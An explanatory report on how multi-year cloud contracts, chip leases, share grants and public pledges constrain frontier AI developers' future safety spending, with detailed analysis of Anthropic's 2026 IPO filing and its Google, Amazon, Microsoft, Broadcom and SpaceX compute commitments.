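# Multi-year commitments and the future safety spending of frontier AI developers

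## What a multi-year commitment does to a later budget

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They buy much of what they need years ahead. A developer may promise to spend a minimum sum with a cloud company by the mid-2030s, lease chips for five years, grant employees shares that they earn by staying, or publicly pledge to reserve computing power for some purpose. Each commitment fixes part of a future budget before anyone knows how much safety work that year's models will need.

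Whether a multi-year commitment restricts a developer's later budget depends on its terms. Some contracts bind for a decade, others can be ended with three months' notice, and some public pledges are not binding.

### Safety spending

Safety spending means the money, staff time and compute that a developer uses for alignment research (work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend), testing, monitoring, safeguards and security. Compute is the processing capacity used to train, study and run models, measured in chips, power or money. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades companies on their practices, covers a range of this work, including tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders before release, bounties for people who find flaws, and monitoring of models that a company uses internally. It does not give the cost of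 any of these. Revenue that a developer loses by holding back a model is also a cost of caution, but it belongs under a separate heading, the cost of delay.

No developer appears to publish a full safety budget. The research group Epoch AI sorts AI companies' costs into research compute, other compute, staffing and the rest, and each category includes some safety spending. Outsiders have tried to estimate safety spending through proxies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, but what labs publish is only a loose measure of what they spend. The closest figure to an internal one is Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. According to the economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), that estimate is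 based on one week of best-effort labels.

Most safety work is not covered by a long-term contract. Safety teams consist of employees and use a share of the chips the developer already rents, and managers can increase or reduce either within a year. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give alignment a fifth of the compute it had then secured, over four years. Compute contracts, share grants and retirement benefits, by contrast, often run for years and involve another party who will object to a cut. Safety work is therefore among the easier things to trim when money runs short, though this is inferred only from the form of the obligations, and managers may choose differently in a bad year.

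### The uncommitted remainder

Two quantities help in comparing cases. The committed share is the part of a future year's budget that the developer already owes under past decisions. The uncommitted remainder is what it has left to decide about:

uncommitted remainder = (revenue + new funding + usable cash) − (committed payments + unavoidable running costs)

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $50 billion in some year and, for now, no new funding or spare cash. It owes $30 billion for compute under a contract it signed three years earlier. Payroll costs $8 billion and other unavoidable costs are $4 billion, which leaves $8 billion. If revenue falls by a fifth, to $40 billion, and the bills stay the same, the developer is $2 billion short.

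| | As planned | Revenue down a fifth | Revenue up a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Committed compute | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Payroll | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Other running costs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Uncommitted remainder | 8 | −2 | 18 |
| Committed share of revenue | 60% | 75% | 50% |

A drop of 16 percent would have eliminated the remainder. If the developer had bought compute month by month and cut the bill in proportion to revenue, it would have paid 24 and kept 4. So the contract accounts for 6 of the 10 that the developer lost.

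In a minimum-spend contract, also called take-or-pay, the buyer owes at least a set sum even if it uses fewer chips. If the developer in the example uses only 22 worth of compute in the lean year, and the contract settles yearly, it owes a further 8 to reach the minimum, which is called a true-up payment. Anthropic's long contract with Amazon has a provision of this kind, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

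The good years in the right-hand column matter as much as the bad years in the middle one, because a fixed bill magnifies both. So far Anthropic has had good years. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), because demand outgrew the capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months before. Committing to too little compute is also a problem. Anthropic fills gaps with short-term compute, which usually costs more per unit. But Anthropic is still exposed to a bad year. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by the reporters Muppidi and Hirsch, points out that many of its customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Much of Anthropic's compute bill would stay the same if they did.

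### What the formula misses

The formula already subtracts safety spending as part of payroll and compute, so the remainder is not the safety budget. Suppose the invented developer's safety staff take up 1 of the 8 in payroll and its safety research uses 5 percent of the compute, or 1.5. It then spends 2.5 on safety, whether the remainder is negative or large.

Under the contract, the developer still chooses how to use the chips, so it can keep paying the 30 and redirect some of the capacity to safety research. To double its safety spending to 5, with 4 for compute and 1 for staff time, it would raise the safety share of compute from 5 to about 13 percent and spend no extra cash. In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its own compute as "a single, fungible pool". But Gan also cites the company's warning that leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change.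 The extra capacity may also do little without more researchers to run experiments.

Redirecting compute to safety work also takes it away from other uses. Tom's Hardware reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers and took in $16.3 billion of revenue. Each dollar of compute that served customers therefore brought in nearly seven dollars on average, and moving it to safety work would be expensive while customers want more than Anthropic can supply. At least two-thirds of the compute bill went to training, research and internal use. Moving some of that compute to safety work generally wouldn't reduce revenue in the same quarter, but it would slow progress on the next model.

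Gan works through this choice in a formal model. At the start, capability research (work on making models stronger) gets 50 percent of compute, customers get 45 percent and safety gets 5 percent. Gan caps how much service customers may lose. If customers can later use the compute that research no longer needs, the best constant split raises safety to 14.8 percent by taking compute only from customers, and no capability is delayed. If they cannot, the best split takes the compute from capability research, and the longest delay is a little over a month. Gan chose the inputs, so the figures only illustrate the trade-off.

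If revenue falls because customers want less, the developer will have idle chips that it has to pay for anyway, and using them for safety research costs almost nothing beyond the researchers' time. A developer can therefore have spare compute in a year when it is short of cash, which the minus 2 in the table doesn't show. Spare compute doesn't help with safety work that needs money, such as hiring security engineers or paying outside testers.

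Cash reserves can also cover a gap. With a reserve of 10, the hypothetical developer could run a deficit of 2 a year for five years. Or it could sell new shares, diluting existing owners' stakes, though investors tend to pay less for shares when revenue has fallen short. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi puts Anthropic's reserves at $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

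### Sums, uses and incentives

A commitment can fix how much a developer pays, how it uses what it buys, or the incentives of the people who decide, and it can fix one of these without the others. A minimum-spend contract fixes the amount but may leave the use open. OpenAI's 2023 pledge concerned use, since it set aside for alignment a share of the compute that the company had already secured. Stock that vests over several years costs a company little cash but affects incentives, because it gives employees, including those who judge whether a model is safe to release, a stake in the company's market value.

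A multi-year commitment can also discourage decisions that the contract formally allows. Suppose the invented developer holds back a model for safety reasons and loses 4 of revenue. Its compute bill stays the same during the delay, so the remainder falls by the full 4, from 8 to 4. The delay is therefore harder to afford than it would be for a company that could return its chips. Funding terms can create similar incentives. Mint reports that Amazon has agreed to finance Anthropic in instalments that depend on the company reaching set levels of computing capacity.

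As long as the company can pay its bills, a rational manager ignores the 30, because the company will owe it in any case. The manager should weigh only the revenue lost to a delay against the reduction in risk. Once the remainder nears zero, the 30 matters a great deal, because a delay can decide whether the company has to raise money or break a contract.

### How accounts show these obligations

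Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it publicly on October 26, 2026 and amended it on November 2. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the company divides its obligations into purchase commitments, operating leases and finance leases. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy services not yet delivered, and it becomes an expense as they arrive. A lease gives the developer the use of particular equipment or buildings for a set period. An operating lease resembles ordinary rent, and a finance lease is closer to buying on credit. Under American accounting rules, a lease normally appears as a liability on the balance sheet once the developer gains access to the equipment, so a binding lease on chips that have not yet arrived can be missing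 from the company's reported liabilities.

Stock-based compensation (pay in shares or rights to shares) counts as an expense, although it may use no cash. Cancelling a share grant would therefore reduce reported costs without freeing the same amount for safety research. Epoch AI includes this compensation in its breakdown of company spending. Accounting losses can mislead in a similar way, so the formula should use only cash flow. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly because the notes it had issued to investors rose in value, while Zvi puts its cash flow for the same months at plus $3.9 billion.

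Headline totals also need careful reading. In September 2026 a Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, put Anthropic's planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more, about 80 percent of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Most of the rest was a rental that Anthropic could largely cancel on 90 days' notice, so Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) treats the rental's headline value separately. A month later, journalists' totals for the contracts ran as high as $807 billion. That sum mixes minimums, maximums and estimates, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against reading it as fixed liabilities.

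The amended filing brought the total to $895.4 billion. A Barron's article in Mint, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, gives $900.9 billion for what appears to be much the same set of obligations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down the lower figure. About $213.8 billion is under agreements that a party can already terminate or that depend on conditions such as a supplier securing financing or a site. The remaining $681.6 billion is on firmer terms. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments because those contracts set no fixed sum.

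A budget depends more on when payments fall due than on their total. Radar Digital reports that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed flat, the payments due would take up roughly all of it, before staff pay. But revenue had just grown 47 percent in a quarter, and the company's reserves could cover a shortfall for some time.

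### Ways out

"Non-cancelable" means that a developer cannot end a contract at will, and it usually still can if the supplier seriously breaks the terms. Across contracts, share plans and pledges, the ways out are these:

- Notice: the developer ends the agreement after a set warning period, where the terms allow it.
- Supplier breach: the supplier fails badly, does not put it right in time, and the developer may leave.
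- Renegotiation: both sides agree on new sums or dates, often in exchange for something else.
- Subletting: the developer rents spare capacity to another company, if the contract permits it and someone wants those chips.
- Redirecting: the developer goes on paying and puts the chips or staff to a different use.
- Paying in shares: the developer saves cash by giving the other side part of the company.
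- Withdrawal: the developer drops or weakens a pledge that nobody can enforce.
- Default: the developer stops paying and faces legal claims, loss of equipment and dearer credit.

Some of these have already happened or are written into contracts. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Anthropic may cover certain lease payments to the chip company Broadcom with notes that convert into shares. On subletting, it cites a rating analyst's view that Google's specialised AI chips would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them. On withdrawal, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause development unilaterally if they neared a danger threshold.

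A developer that has simply changed its mind about safety has fewer realistic options than the list suggests. Supplier breach depends on someone else's failure, and default would damage the company that is supposed to do the safety work. Notice, renegotiation and redirecting are more likely, but only redirecting can usually be done without another party's consent or a clause agreed years before.

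Four questions, then, apply to any commitment of this kind:

1. What does the developer owe, and when?
2. Who can enforce it?
3. How can the developer get out, and at what cost?
4. What does the commitment leave for a change in safety priorities?

Contracts and filings contain much of the information needed to answer the questions about debts, enforcement and exits. The question about safety requires more inference, because the developers publish far more detail about what they owe for chips than about how they use them.

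## Anthropic's minimum-spend cloud contracts and chip leases

Anthropic's largest firm obligations are to four suppliers. It rents computing capacity from the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and has promised each a minimum sum. It has also signed five-year equipment leases connected with Broadcom, for TPUs (tensor processing units, the AI chips that Google and Broadcom develop together).

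The sums grew while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September and reported on it in a story that CNA carried. Anthropic filed publicly in October and amended the filing for the second time on November 10.

| Minimum owed, $ billion | September draft | October filing | November amendments | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 |
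| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | 47.2 | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Three clouds together | 252.5 | 269.4 | 278.5 | |
| Broadcom-related leases | 161.2 | 161.2 | about 161 | five years each |

The October figures come from Tom's Hardware. For November, TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* gives the new Google and Microsoft minimums, and Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives the sums for Amazon and Broadcom. The three cloud minimums total $26 billion more in the last amendment than in the draft, and Microsoft's is 50% higher.

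The growth is steeper over a longer period. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. National Law Review puts them at $313.8 billion in the November 2 amendment. So most of what Anthropic has to pay its cloud suppliers in 2028 or 2030 results from decisions it made in a single year.

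### The true-up payment

Anthropic describes the Google clause in one sentence of the draft: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon contract has similar terms. An invented shortfall on the $110 billion Amazon contract shows how the clause works:

1. Anthropic plans to buy $12 billion of capacity a year for ten years, which would come to $120 billion and clear the minimum.
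2. It keeps to the plan for eight years and spends $96 billion.
3. Demand for its models then falls, and it buys only $4 billion in each of the last two years. Its total spending is $104 billion.
4. Amazon compares the total with the minimum, and Anthropic pays the missing $6 billion. It gets no capacity in return.

Anthropic has cut its purchases by $16 billion but saved only $10 billion. It would have saved only $2 billion if the contract set a separate $11 billion minimum for each year. Anthropic would then owe $7 billion in each of the two years with reduced purchases, because the extra $1 billion it had bought in every earlier year wouldn't offset those shortfalls. Mint describes only an overall minimum, which is consistent with the $10 billion saving.

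A finance team that foresaw the shortfall would have a reason to use more chips. In the example, Anthropic could use another $6 billion of computing in the last two years, for safety research or anything else, at no extra charge.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic pays only as its suppliers deliver capacity, not from the day it signs. A late data center therefore delays part of the bill, along with the research and revenue that Anthropic expected from it.

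### Leaving a cloud contract

Anthropic can end the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts if the supplier commits an uncured material breach, meaning a serious failure that it doesn't fix in time. For example, if a supplier left a large part of the promised chips offline for months, Anthropic would give notice and could leave only if the supplier failed to restore them within a set period. Deciding to train fewer models would not give Anthropic this right.

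The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic drop tranches (batches of capacity) that Microsoft has not yet delivered. This option covers less capacity with each delivery, so it matters most in the early years. Anthropic's contract with Nscale, a smaller cloud company, is worth up to $44.6 billion and lets Anthropic leave if Nscale misses certain delivery or availability targets.

Anthropic already has one exit of this kind. Lambda, another smaller cloud company, did not secure the lease on a facility by the agreed date, and TNOnline reports that either side may now cancel $34.9 billion of a $41.3 billion commitment. Neither has given notice, and Anthropic said in the November 10 amendment that it did not currently intend to. Anthropic could cancel to reduce its bill for the early 2030s without breaking any promise, but it seems to want the chips more than the savings.

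### The Broadcom leases

The leases are stricter than the cloud contracts. According to CNA, neither side can cancel them except after a default. A default by Anthropic could be far more expensive than a true-up payment. CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports a warning in the prospectus that some missed payments or other failures could make a substantial part of the lease obligations due at once. If Anthropic owed $30 billion a year for five years and defaulted after the first year, it might have to pay a large part of the remaining $120 billion immediately.

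Broadcom has agreed to give Anthropic credit on the leases, under which Anthropic may make up to $42 billion of its lease payments in convertible notes. That would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion rent on one five-year lease. In return, Anthropic has put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

The interest rate on the notes rises from 9 percent to 13 percent if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, UA.News reports. On the full $42 billion, that would raise annual interest from about $3.8 billion to $5.5 billion. The holder may then also convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price, so that $85 of debt buys $100 of shares. A revenue shortfall would therefore reduce the uncommitted remainder and raise the cost of filling the gap.

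The same report describes a $63 billion arrangement in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. Under a guarantee to the lenders, Broadcom covers any gap between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price if Anthropic stops paying. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would still be $11 billion short. The guarantee protects the lenders and does not reduce Anthropic's rent. But Broadcom could lose up to about $43 billion, so it has good reason to reschedule payments before a default.

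### Reconciling the totals

The four obligations in the September draft total $413.7 billion. A largely cancelable rental of chips from Elon Musk's companies, for up to $84.5 billion, and an agreement with the chipmaker AMD, for about $20 billion, bring the total to the $518 billion that Reuters reported. The four obligations make up 80 percent of that total, the same share that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

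IBTimes UK reports that MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion a month later. The difference comes from larger contracts, more suppliers and one big estimate:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| September draft, six partners | 518.2 |
| Higher minimums for Google and Microsoft | + 16.9 |
| Larger SpaceX rental | + 36.0 |
| Nscale and Lambda | + 85.9 |
| TPU capacity due in 2028 to 2031, upper estimate | + 150.0 |
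| October filing, upper end | 807.0 |

The TPU estimate accounts for more than half of the increase. It is not a fixed obligation, and the amount Anthropic pays will depend on how much capacity its suppliers make available.

Anthropic's November total of $895.4 billion excludes that estimate, so it is not just the $807 billion plus a few new deals. The contracts with named suppliers and stated sums come to about $644 billion after the change to Google's minimum. The remaining $250 billion or so must belong to agreements that the filing does not describe individually. Much of this is probably for buildings and power, since payments run to 2045 and the longest of the named cloud contracts ends in 2036. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power terms last 20 years, and that by the end of June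 the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* gives a lower figure, $417 billion, for future minimum payments on equipment and data-center leases and cloud services. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* adds the TPU estimate for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion, and dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. That date looks wrong, since Anthropic's largest cloud contracts began only in the spring of 2026. The figure more likely covers agreements that Anthropic signed after 2025.

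### A yearly floor

Spread evenly over their terms, the minimums in the September draft average about $15.2 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $4.8 billion for Microsoft, or $31 billion together. The November minimums raise this total to about $35 billion a year.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $32.6 billion annualized. A $31 billion annual floor would have taken 95 percent of the annualized figure. By the third quarter, annualized revenue was about $68 billion, and the higher floor took only about half. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, enough to pay $31 billion a year for more than four years with no revenue. On these figures, the three cloud contracts are a large but manageable expense.

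The real schedule is not flat, though, and the cloud contracts are only part of it. The November 10 amendment gives a total of $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of it falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Subtracting one from the other shows where the weight lies:

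| Period | Total, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of about $22 billion a year. The bill for the coming year is three times that pace, and the annual bill for the following three years averages five times that pace.

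Anthropic can still get out of some of its spending commitments for late 2027 to 2030. In early November, $213.8 billion of its commitments were conditional or open to termination. If all of that fell within this period and was never spent, the remaining commitments would average $51 billion a year. Some of it falls earlier or later, so the firm commitments probably average well above $51 billion a year and below $117 billion.

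Whether these payments are too large depends on Anthropic's revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic forecasts $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. Payments of $117 billion would take up 60 percent of revenue at $195 billion. If revenue were a third lower, at $130 billion, they would take up 90 percent, and payroll would have to come out of the remaining $13 billion. The lowest bill, $51 billion, would take up 26 percent of the forecast revenue and 39 percent of the lower figure.

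The share sale has since given Anthropic more protection against a bad year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic itself raised about $79.4 billion in the offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports a further $26 billion from a private sale of shares to business partners, and $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. These sums total about $237 billion before some fees. If revenue fell $65 billion a year below forecast and Anthropic kept spending as planned, this would cover the shortfall for three to four years.

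### The case for booking ahead, and against

Anthropic argues that computing power is scarce and that a company that waits will not get it. The draft prospectus describes future demand for advanced AI as "limited principally by the availability of compute". Suppliers need time to build data centers, and they build for customers who have signed contracts. Anthropic also cannot count on finding spare capacity at the big cloud providers. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that the company was struggling to secure enough from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly regard it as a competitor.

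Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 support this argument. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to its explanation, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it had bought $5 billion of compute on short-term terms, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and had booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. A 12 percent lower price on the short-term compute would have erased the loss.

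Critics worry that the booked capacity will arrive before there are enough customers to use it, which Observer argues would leave Anthropic paying for idle computers. Many large companies still use AI for basic tasks that older models can handle, and cheaper rival models appear every month. Anthropic would be affected quickly if customers lost enthusiasm, since five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners, quoted by Infobae, expects Anthropic to be profitable within a quarter or two and then return to losses. Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co. calls the deals between Anthropic and Broadcom "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies' revenues.

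These positions conflict less than they seem. 2026 showed that Anthropic had signed up for too little computing capacity, and too late, for that year. That is weak evidence about whether it has signed up for too much in 2029, when the contracts will be several times larger and rivals' new data centers will also be running.

Safety work could run short of chips if demand stays ahead of supply, or short of money if it doesn't.

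Anthropic may also need to do more safety work soon. Rijo points to a new passage in the November 2 amendment, in which Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up progress in AI, and crossing it would trigger extra safety requirements. If Anthropic crosses it in the coming year, it will have to meet those requirements in the same months that $70.7 billion falls due.

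### Suppliers as investors and rivals

The companies that can enforce these contracts also own part of Anthropic. At the offering price, Amazon and Google each held shares worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal. Broadcom, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet took part in the $26 billion private sale, along with the chip companies AMD, Nvidia and TSMC.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's products. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' clouds, up from 11 percent in 2023. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic warns in the filing that these companies can see its prices and terms and might favor their own AI models. In the draft it added that their incentives "may not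 be fully aligned" with its own.

This mix of roles could make a supplier either more lenient or harsher in a bad year. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is about $11 billion a year, and Amazon would lose about as much if Anthropic's share price fell by a tenth. Amazon might well accept later payments to avoid a crisis that would reduce the value of its stake by more. But it also develops competing models, so it could benefit from a weaker Anthropic. Amazon has no vote and no seat on the board, according to Mint, so its influence comes mainly through the contracts and the financing attached to them.

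If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons, the cloud providers would lose fees on sales of that model, and as shareholders they would share in any fall in the company's value. They would still be entitled to the minimum spending in their contracts. No term reported in the press reduces what Anthropic owes in the event of such a delay.

### Safety in the filing

Anthropic discloses no safety budget. Its safety spending is spread across cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and other reported cost lines. Tom's Hardware notes that the company also doesn't explain how it divides compute between training, research and customers. Outlook Business lists computing infrastructure and hiring among the planned uses of the money from the share sale, but no sum for safety.

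The blogger Zvi reads the filing as playing down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a poor guide to that willingness, because its readers are deciding whether to buy the shares. Chief executive Dario Amodei was much firmer on the day trading began. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to train and release its models, and would direct more of its talent to checking that they are safe, but he gave no figures.

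The company's legal form gives him some room to keep it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders can't easily force them to cut safety work. But neither arrangement releases the company from a debt to Google or Broadcom.

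Anthropic's spending on safety compute is probably small compared with these commitments. Tom's Hardware calculates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has estimated that safety accounts for 6 percent of its research compute. If that share applied to the full $5.93 billion, safety compute cost about $360 million in those six months, or roughly $700 million a year. This estimate is rough and excludes salaries, security and other costs. Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash over the same six months. Doubling its safety compute would cost little compared with a $35 billion spending floor.

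If holding back a model reduced Anthropic's revenue by a tenth for six months, it would cost the company about $3.4 billion at the third quarter's rate of revenue. That is nearly five times the estimated cost of a year of safety compute.

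## Anthropic's rental of SpaceX data centers on 90 days' notice

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is much easier to leave than its cloud contracts. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and now owns the Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. It also develops Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude models.

Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026 that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed the terms in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips, some of them in the newer Colossus II.

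### The period before notice

The May prospectus did not say that notice could be given only after an initial three months. Musk wrote on X on May 28 that the deal was a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice on either side after that. He added that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. The following Monday, SpaceX amended the prospectus to include the three-month restriction, and Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes the new wording.

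Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have been counting the notice period as part of the lease. Read literally, his post describes a minimum of nine months. The prospectus is more reliable because SpaceX is legally responsible for its contents.

The two companies then enlarged the deal and extended the initial period. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares both companies' filings. Anthropic's October filing describes two agreements. Neither side can cancel one before January 2027 or the other before March 2027, but after that either side can cancel with 90 days' written notice. The filing gives only the months, so estimates of the earliest exit dates differ. Cape Fear Advisors put them in early April and at the end of May, while Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) puts them in late April and late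 June.

### The firm debt and the headline total

The possible total has grown from about $45 billion in May to $84.5 billion in Anthropic's September draft and $120.5 billion in October. The firm part is far smaller:

| | June 2026 terms | October 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if nobody gives notice | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
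| First date for notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Firm debt once notice is possible | $3.75 billion | about $9.3 billion |
| Firm debt as a share of the total | 8% | 8% |

After the initial period, Anthropic is committed to paying about three months' rent at any time until it gives notice. Each month before then, it pays one month's rent and commits to another.

For now, Anthropic is committed to paying more than that because it cannot yet give notice. It expects to have all the capacity and pay the full $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Rent at that rate would total $12.4 billion for the four months through March, or $21.7 billion for the seven months through June. The firm commitment at the start of December therefore falls between those sums, or 10 to 18 percent of the headline total. The exact figure depends on the dates and on how the rent is split between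 the two agreements.

Anthropic isn't committed to paying the full headline total, because the deal has a 90-day exit. SpaceX disclosed the exit immediately after the monthly price and end date. Multiplying the price by the number of months gives a total like the one in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), which also mentioned the exit. But some analysts went on to treat the payments as secured revenue that helped justify SpaceX's share price, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. Barchart instead called the deal a six-month rental. Six months is the correct minimum, but both companies may be happy to continue until 2029.

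In May the American securities regulator asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the Anthropic agreements publicly, which it would have to do if its business substantially depended on them. SpaceX replied that its business did not depend on them, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice, as Cape Fear Advisors report. In the third quarter, one customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

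### What the exit is worth

At the full rate, the rental costs about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the combined average yearly minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic could stop paying this from the summer of 2027 by giving two written notices 90 days in advance.

Being able to cancel on 90 days' notice would have helped the hypothetical developer that ended its bad year $2 billion short. Suppose $6 billion of its $30 billion of compute had been on those terms and it had given notice on the first day of the year. It would have paid $1.5 billion for the notice period and saved $4.5 billion, ending the year with $2.5 billion left over.

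The right to cancel on 90 days' notice is less useful for a short safety delay. If Anthropic held back a model for two months, the delay would end before the notice period did, and Anthropic would have saved nothing by then. It would then have to rent the chips again at the market price, if SpaceX still had them. Cancelling is better suited to a slowdown of a year or more, though Anthropic would lose the revenue from those chips.

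Reports conflict on whether Anthropic intends to stop renting. On November 11, an account on X posted what it called a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts. According to the summary, the deal would end by mid-2027. Neither company has confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the chips back but that he expected the opposite. A week later, he said Anthropic was "extremely likely" to keep renting and would probably want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. That would be several times SpaceX's total capacity in September, and there is no contract for it.

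Musk has an interest in reassuring SpaceX's shareholders, and an anonymous summary is also weak evidence. Anthropic will at least have alternatives by then, because the first gigawatt of its AMD chips is due in the first half of 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors (*SpaceX, Adding It Up*). The analyst Kutgun Maral, quoted in *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*, sees little near-term risk to SpaceX's revenue because Anthropic is short of compute and has plenty of cash.

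### SpaceX can leave too

Anthropic can end the rental, but it also runs the risk that SpaceX will end it. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that SpaceX's prospectus lists Anthropic among its main competitors and acknowledges that SpaceX must weigh its customer's needs against its own, such as training the next Grok. If SpaceX needed the chips for Grok, it could take them back, which would also weaken a competitor.

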